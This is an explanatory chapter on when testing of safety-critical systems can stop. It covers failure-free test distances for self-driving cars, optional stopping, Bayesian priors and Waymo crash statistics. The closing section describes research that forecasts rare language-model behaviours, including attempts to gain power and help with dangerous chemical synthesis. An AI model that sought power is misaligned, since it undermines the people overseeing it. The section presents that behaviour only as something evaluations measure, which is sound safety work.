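When a system has several faults, one testing method can find more of them than another and still leave the system less reliable. In an example by Frankl and colleagues, one large fault causes failures in 1% of uses and five small faults cause failures in 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The target is a failure rate of 1% or less, so the tester has to find either the large fault or all five small ones. The tester runs six tests. In directed testing, each test targets the part of the input space around a different fault, and the test for the large fault has a 1% chance of finding it.

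| Method | Finds at least one fault | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 6% |
| Directed, certain to find every small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Directed, 70% chance for each small fault | 99.8% | 18% |
| Directed, 50% chance for each small fault | 97% | 4% |
| Directed, certain to find four small faults, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the directed tester has very good intuition and almost always finds something, but reaches the target less often than the operational tester. Directed testing still gives a slightly lower average failure rate after repair, for example 1.24% compared with 1.44% when the chance is 50%. The better method therefore also depends on whether the developer wants a low average or a good chance of meeting a limit.

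Real faults can differ in frequency far more than this. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a thousand such bugs prevents as many failures as repairing one bug that appears every five years. But failures also differ in severity, so a rare fault that kills people may deserve repair before a common one that causes a brief, harmless stop.

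Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes a fault without adding another. The second assumption is doubtful for a neural network because retraining can introduce new failures. After retraining, developers therefore need to repeat the earlier directed tests and draw a new operational sample.

When a system fails extremely rarely, operational tests will almost never find another failure, so directed testing is the only realistic way for testers to improve it further. But Frankl and colleagues stress that directed testing can't show how reliable the system has become.

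## Deciding when enough tests have been run

Testing has to end before testers can be certain that no failure remains. A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, that determines when testing ends and with what verdict. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of such a rule as an open problem in scenario-based testing. They argue that the rule should depend on the residual risk that assessors will accept, meaning the rate of harmful failure that remains after testing and repair.

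### Running out of money or new failures

Test campaigns often end when the budget runs out, whether or not the results show that the system is robust enough. Suppose a team has the budget for 10,000 simulated cut-ins, a fair sample of real ones, and the car passes them all. As with 10,000 random images, the failure rate is then below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is enough to meet a limit of 0.1%, but far from enough to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

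Testers also tend to stop when they no longer find new failures. Suppose they run 1,000 tests a week and find 20 new failures in the first week, 6 in the second and none in the third. A fault that causes a failure in one test out of 5,000 has an 82% chance of staying hidden that third week. In a fleet that meets a million such situations a day, it would cause about 200 failures a day. The search method may also explain the lack of new failures, since a search that keeps returning to one kind of collision will miss the others.

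Software reliability growth models forecast failures by fitting a curve to the record of past failures and extending it. They assume that a system becomes more reliable as developers repair its faults. Researchers have applied them to disengagements, the occasions when a human takes over from a self-driving test car. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust such a model in advance, especially for highly reliable software. Even a model that has generally been accurate for a system can occasionally make a seriously wrong prediction.

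### Coverage targets

A coverage target gives testers a fixed end point, but that point depends on how finely engineers divide the parameter ranges, and nothing about traffic determines the right number of parts. If they divide the range of each of the four cut-in parameters into 5 parts, they get 625 cells, which 625 tests can cover. With 10 parts per range, the same tests of the same car cover 6% of 10,000 cells, and with 20 parts, they cover 0.4% of 160,000.

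A coarse division is harmless if the car behaves similarly throughout each cell, but Betschinske and colleagues report that this does not hold in general. They also report that a survey of the field found no method for ensuring it, and they found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

Full coverage doesn't measure the residual risk either. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 cut-ins, and the failures are spread evenly over the 625 cells. A suite with one random test in each cell has a 54% chance of finding no failures. In that case, the report would show 100% coverage and no failures, the same result it would show for a car that fails once in a billion cut-ins.

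Coverage can support a narrower claim about whether engineers have seen all the relevant types of scenario. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by Hauer and colleagues for calculating the chance that a type with a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving data. For example, if a type occurs once per 10,000 km on average, the chance that it never appears in 50,000 km is only 0.7%. Engineers could use this method to decide when to stop looking for new types of scenario, but it doesn't measure how often the car fails in them.

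### How far a system has to drive without a failure

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. It gives a rule for when to stop testing, based on an acceptable rate of harm. Its worked example is automatic emergency braking, which may detect an obstacle that isn't there and brake so suddenly that the car behind hits the vehicle. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance human drivers travel between such collisions. The system must not brake without cause more than once in that distance.

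To turn an acceptable rate A into a test distance, engineers assume that events occur independently and at a constant rate. Over a distance τ, a system exactly at the limit will then have Aτ events on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−Aτ). If the permitted error is α, the distance must be long enough to make this chance no larger than α. Setting e^(−Aτ) = α gives

τ = −ln(α)/A.

Showing at α = 0.05 that a driving system has fewer than one event per 100 million km requires about 300 million km of driving without an event. A system exactly at that limit has about a 5% chance of driving this far without an event, and a worse system has an even smaller chance.

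A plan can also allow a fixed number of events, k. The test distance must then be long enough that a system whose true event rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of k or fewer events. The table uses the same limit of one event per 100 million km.

| Events allowed | Distance | Chance of passing at the limit | At half the limit | At a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million km | 5% | 22% | 74% |
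| 1 | 474 million km | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 million km | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The zero-failure plan is the shortest, but it rejects many systems that are safe enough. A system twice as safe as required would still fail the test 78% of the time. Developers who expect their system to be only slightly safer than required therefore need a longer plan that allows some failures.

The distance also depends on α, and ISO 21448 does not prescribe a value. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses a confidence level of 67%. For the limit above, this level would shorten the test to 111 million km, but a system exactly at the limit would pass a third of the time. At 99% confidence, the distance would be 461 million km.

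A system that passes a test at the 95% confidence level may have less than a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 90 have failure rates just over the permitted limit and 10 have a tenth of the permitted rate. The zero-failure plan will pass about 4.5 of the first group and 7.4 of the second, so more than a third of the systems that pass will be unacceptable.

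The rule also requires that the test routes match the operational profile and that the failure rate stay constant. Three hundred million kilometres of summer driving, for example, provide little evidence of how well a car drives on ice.

### Failed tests and changed systems

Suppose a system has one event during a zero-failure test of 300 million km. The developer might extend the test to 474 million km, the distance required by a plan that allows one event, and claim a pass if no further event occurs. This option would raise the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% for a system whose event rate is exactly at the limit. A second extension, to 630 million km with two events allowed, would raise it to 9.4%. If the developer could keep extending the test indefinitely, the system would be certain to pass eventually.

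Statisticians call this optional stopping. Each plan in the table has an error of 5% only if the developer chooses it before seeing any results. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test. Engineers may have to modify the system and begin a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been.

When a developer modifies the system, the count of test kilometres has to restart from zero, because the earlier kilometres are evidence about a different system, and even a small software change can alter behaviour substantially. If the old kilometres still counted, the modified system could pass mainly on an earlier version's results.

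Developers can avoid some of the repeated driving by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice in industry. Replay works best when the system rarely intervenes, as with emergency braking, because recorded traffic can't react to a different manoeuvre. The recordings are also no longer a reliable substitute for driving once engineers change or reposition the car's sensors.

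### From mileage arguments to fleet data

Testing alone can't demonstrate the reliability required of software that must almost never fail, a point for which Zhao and colleagues cite 1993 work by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars and concluded that the required mileage was so large that developers would need other methods and regulators would need adaptable rules.

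Standards have not settled how much testing is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions as for systems that a driver supervises constantly. They point out that if the test distance for self-driving cars were calculated from acceptable risk, in the same way as for supervised systems, the distance would be infeasible.

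At least one fleet has since driven the kind of distance that once seemed out of reach. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the driverless taxi company's crash data page, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. The page compares the taxis' crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
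|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reached a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read accounts of hundreds of crashes that companies had reported to the federal government, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, to compare them with police records of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

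Judgements about which crashes to keep were subjective, and the comparison areas were larger than the areas where Waymo operated. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why injuries were rare. But the choice of crashes and areas is unlikely to explain a difference this large, and insurance data are consistent with it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

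More miles also settle questions that a smaller study leaves open. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, so their interval ran from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger dataset had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected of human drivers.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars had none in the 50 million miles studied, but a fleet with the human rate would have a 33% chance of the same result.

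At the human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death. If none of them was fatal, the comparison would strongly favour Waymo. If all three were, a fleet with the human rate would still have a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. The human rate also includes driving on faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal, so it may be too high for a fair comparison.

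These results combine many versions of the software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after Waymo's first 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million, so there is no sign that the reduction shrank much as the service grew. But if one version had driven 5 million miles and caused injury crashes three times as often as the others, the combined rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, too little to reveal the problem.

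Testing each version separately would take too long. In the four areas where Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, they drove another 92 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about a year to cover 300 million km. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the record afterwards to check the process.

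The data are now strong evidence that Waymo's service, where it has operated, has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They don't cover snow, and they are much weaker evidence about a new city or another company's cars. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage figures, and companies other than Waymo publish few or none. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

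### Shorter tests and what they assume

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road-testing distance that ISO 21448 requires. Most of these methods substitute an assumption for some of the driving. The researchers found none that was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that could replace road testing completely.

One approach uses the fact that a hazardous action doesn't always cause harm. Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of unnecessary braking events, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions cause injury. Only one unnecessary braking event in 200 then leads to an injury. Engineers can therefore set the limit on these events 200 times higher than the limit on injuries, which cuts the required test distance from 300 million km to 1.5 million. But if the system brakes unnecessarily mainly in heavy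 traffic, another car may be close behind in 50% of cases, which would make the limit five times too lenient.

Engineers can also split the hazardous action into steps. Suppose an emergency braking system wrongly predicts a collision once per 10,000 km and brakes on one in 10,000 of these false predictions. It then brakes unnecessarily once per 100 million km. Engineers can measure the first rate quickly, but confirming the second with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 false predictions without braking. Collecting those takes 300 million km of driving, no less than measuring unnecessary braking directly. The method saves driving only if engineers can use recordings from older vehicles, and they must then show that the recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction.

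Redundancy can reduce the number of tests much more, provided the sensors' errors are independent. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same object about once in 100 million. Engineers could then test each sensor on about 30,000 objects instead of testing the pair on 300 million. But if even 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the radar, the pair will miss about one object in a million, a hundred times as many, and testing the sensors separately would not reveal this.

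Sequential testing lets engineers check the results as they arrive. Abraham Wald's version compares two possibilities, for example that the system has one event per 100 million km (the limit) or one per 500 million km. After each stretch of driving, engineers calculate how much more likely the results are under the second possibility than under the first. If the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing the system are each set at 5%, it passes after 368 million km without an event, and each event adds 201 million km to the distance required. It fails if a second event occurs before 34 million km or a third before about 235 million.

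The shortest test a system can pass is longer than the 300 million km of the zero-failure plan, but a single event no longer ends the test. The test is guaranteed to limit how often an unacceptable system passes only if both possibilities are set at least as strict as the acceptable limit. Betschinske and colleagues found that an earlier proposal had set one of them less strict than that, and so lost the guarantee.

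Extreme value analysis estimates the crash rate from near misses, which are more common than crashes. Engineers record a measure such as the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the most dangerous values, and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs. In studies by Åsljung and colleagues, this gave results consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the zero-failure rule, but the estimate depended heavily on the choice of measure. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, so it would miss the risk from a car that usually leaves pedestrians plenty of room but occasionally doesn't detect one at all.

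### Splitting the risk by scenario

Engineers can also give each type of scenario its own share of the acceptable risk and test each type separately. Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in occurs once per 10,000 km, and engineers allow it a tenth of the overall limit, or one crash per billion km. The car may then crash in at most one of every 100,000 such cut-ins, and the zero-failure rule requires about 300,000 successful tests. Encountering that many on ordinary roads would take 3 billion km, but a simulator can run them without the driving in between.

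The saving comes from the simulator, while splitting the tests by scenario type increases the number needed. If ten types of scenario are equally common and each gets a tenth of the limit, each type needs as many successful tests as the whole system did before, so the total is ten times as large. The result also depends on a complete list of scenario types, a good estimate of how often each occurs and a simulator that gives the right failure rate.

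*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) combines limits of this kind with fixed rules. One is that the car must never collide when everyone else behaves reasonably, and a single violation fails the whole system. When another road user behaves unreasonably, even a good car may sometimes crash, so the scheme records how severe each outcome was. For each level of severity, it compares the rate of outcomes at least that severe with a limit set by the regulator. Because each rate includes worse outcomes, a collision also counts towards the limit on driving too close, so a car can't meet that limit by colliding instead.

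Fixed rules are quick to apply and can expose a design fault in one run, but passing them doesn't establish a rate. Myers and Saigol illustrate this with a common scenario in which the limit for severe outcomes is one in 10 million. Completing 10 million simulated runs without a severe outcome doesn't demonstrate safety, because a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result. The zero-failure rule would require 30 million runs. Two severe outcomes in 10 million runs wouldn't show that the system is unsafe either, because a system at the limit would have at least two 26% of the time.

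A regulator has to decide in advance who benefits from an inconclusive result. If the developer has to prove that the system is safe, many good systems will need very long tests. If the regulator has to prove that it is unsafe, a short test favours the developer, because it is unlikely to produce enough evidence to fail the system.

Myers and Saigol apply the limit to each functional scenario separately, so the total rate of severe events allowed grows with the number of scenarios. With 50 scenarios and a limit of one severe event per 100 million km for each, a system could have one severe event every 2 million km and still meet every limit. An assessor therefore also needs a limit on the total.

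### Using earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved some of its properties, or operated an earlier version for years. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive.

The choice of prior can shorten a test without any new evidence. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, requires the same 300 million km as the zero-failure rule. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also consider neutral, puts more weight on low rates and requires 192 million km. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a prior.

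Conservative Bayesian inference requires less detail. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the method calculates the result for the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose they are 90% confident that the system's rate is no more than a tenth of the limit A, and make no other claim. The calculation for a test without events then runs as follows:

1. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly A/10 and the other 10% just above A, where a bad system is most likely to get through the test. The odds that the system is acceptable start at 9 to 1.
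2. Over a distance τ, the chance of having no event is e^(−0.1Aτ) for the good system and about e^(−Aτ) for the bad one. A drive without events therefore multiplies the odds by e^(0.9Aτ).
3. To be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit, engineers need odds of 19 to 1. This requires e^(0.9Aτ) = 19/9, or Aτ = 0.83.

For a rate of one event per 100 million km, the engineers need to test over 83 million km instead of 300 million. If they start with only 50% confidence, they need 327 million km, so they save no testing.

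The method also breaks down if a single event occurs. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at a rate of zero, which the event rules out, so the engineers are left with no confidence. To avoid this, they have to state and defend a lowest plausible rate as well.

The main difficulty is justifying the initial 90% confidence. A proof that a controller keeps a safe distance could support it, but only as far as engineers trust the proof's model of the sensors and traffic. If they see a 20% chance that the model omits something important, the proof can't justify 90% confidence in the car. The old version's operating record can support the 90% if the new version is probably no worse, but that is hard to argue after retraining. Zhao and colleagues consider it an open problem to find suitable priors for self-driving cars and translate them into beliefs about failure rates.

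### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Widely used language models answer so many requests that even a very low failure rate can cause frequent harm. A statistical certificate based on 1,000 prompts without a harmful response would still allow about 3 million harmful responses in a billion requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information from each test than whether the response was harmful. They study each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the behaviour being tested for. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 will almost certainly look safe if evaluators try it once. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so evaluators can often work out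 how likely a particular harmful response is without waiting for it to appear.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of any single query eliciting a given behaviour grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose this probability is one in a million among 100 queries, and one in 100,000 among 1,000. If it keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, it will reach about one in 100 among a million queries. A behaviour that never appeared in the small test would then probably appear in use. The researchers made such forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power.

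As with near misses in traffic, the forecast assumes that the most extreme cases in use follow the trend seen in testing. It could fail if users ask different kinds of questions, or if an attacker finds a phrasing unlike anything in the sample. A forecast for a billion requests would also need about a million test queries to stay within the range that Jones and colleagues demonstrated.

A forecast becomes part of a stopping rule only if the developer decides beforehand how many queries to test, which forecast rate is acceptable and what happens if the model exceeds it. Readers cannot tell from a published result of "no harmful responses in 2,000 prompts" whether 2,000 was the planned number or how many earlier versions failed. Suppose a developer tests 14 versions on fresh prompts, and each version is exactly at the acceptable limit and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that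 at least one passes is 51%, and an evaluation that covers only the released version would omit the other 13.
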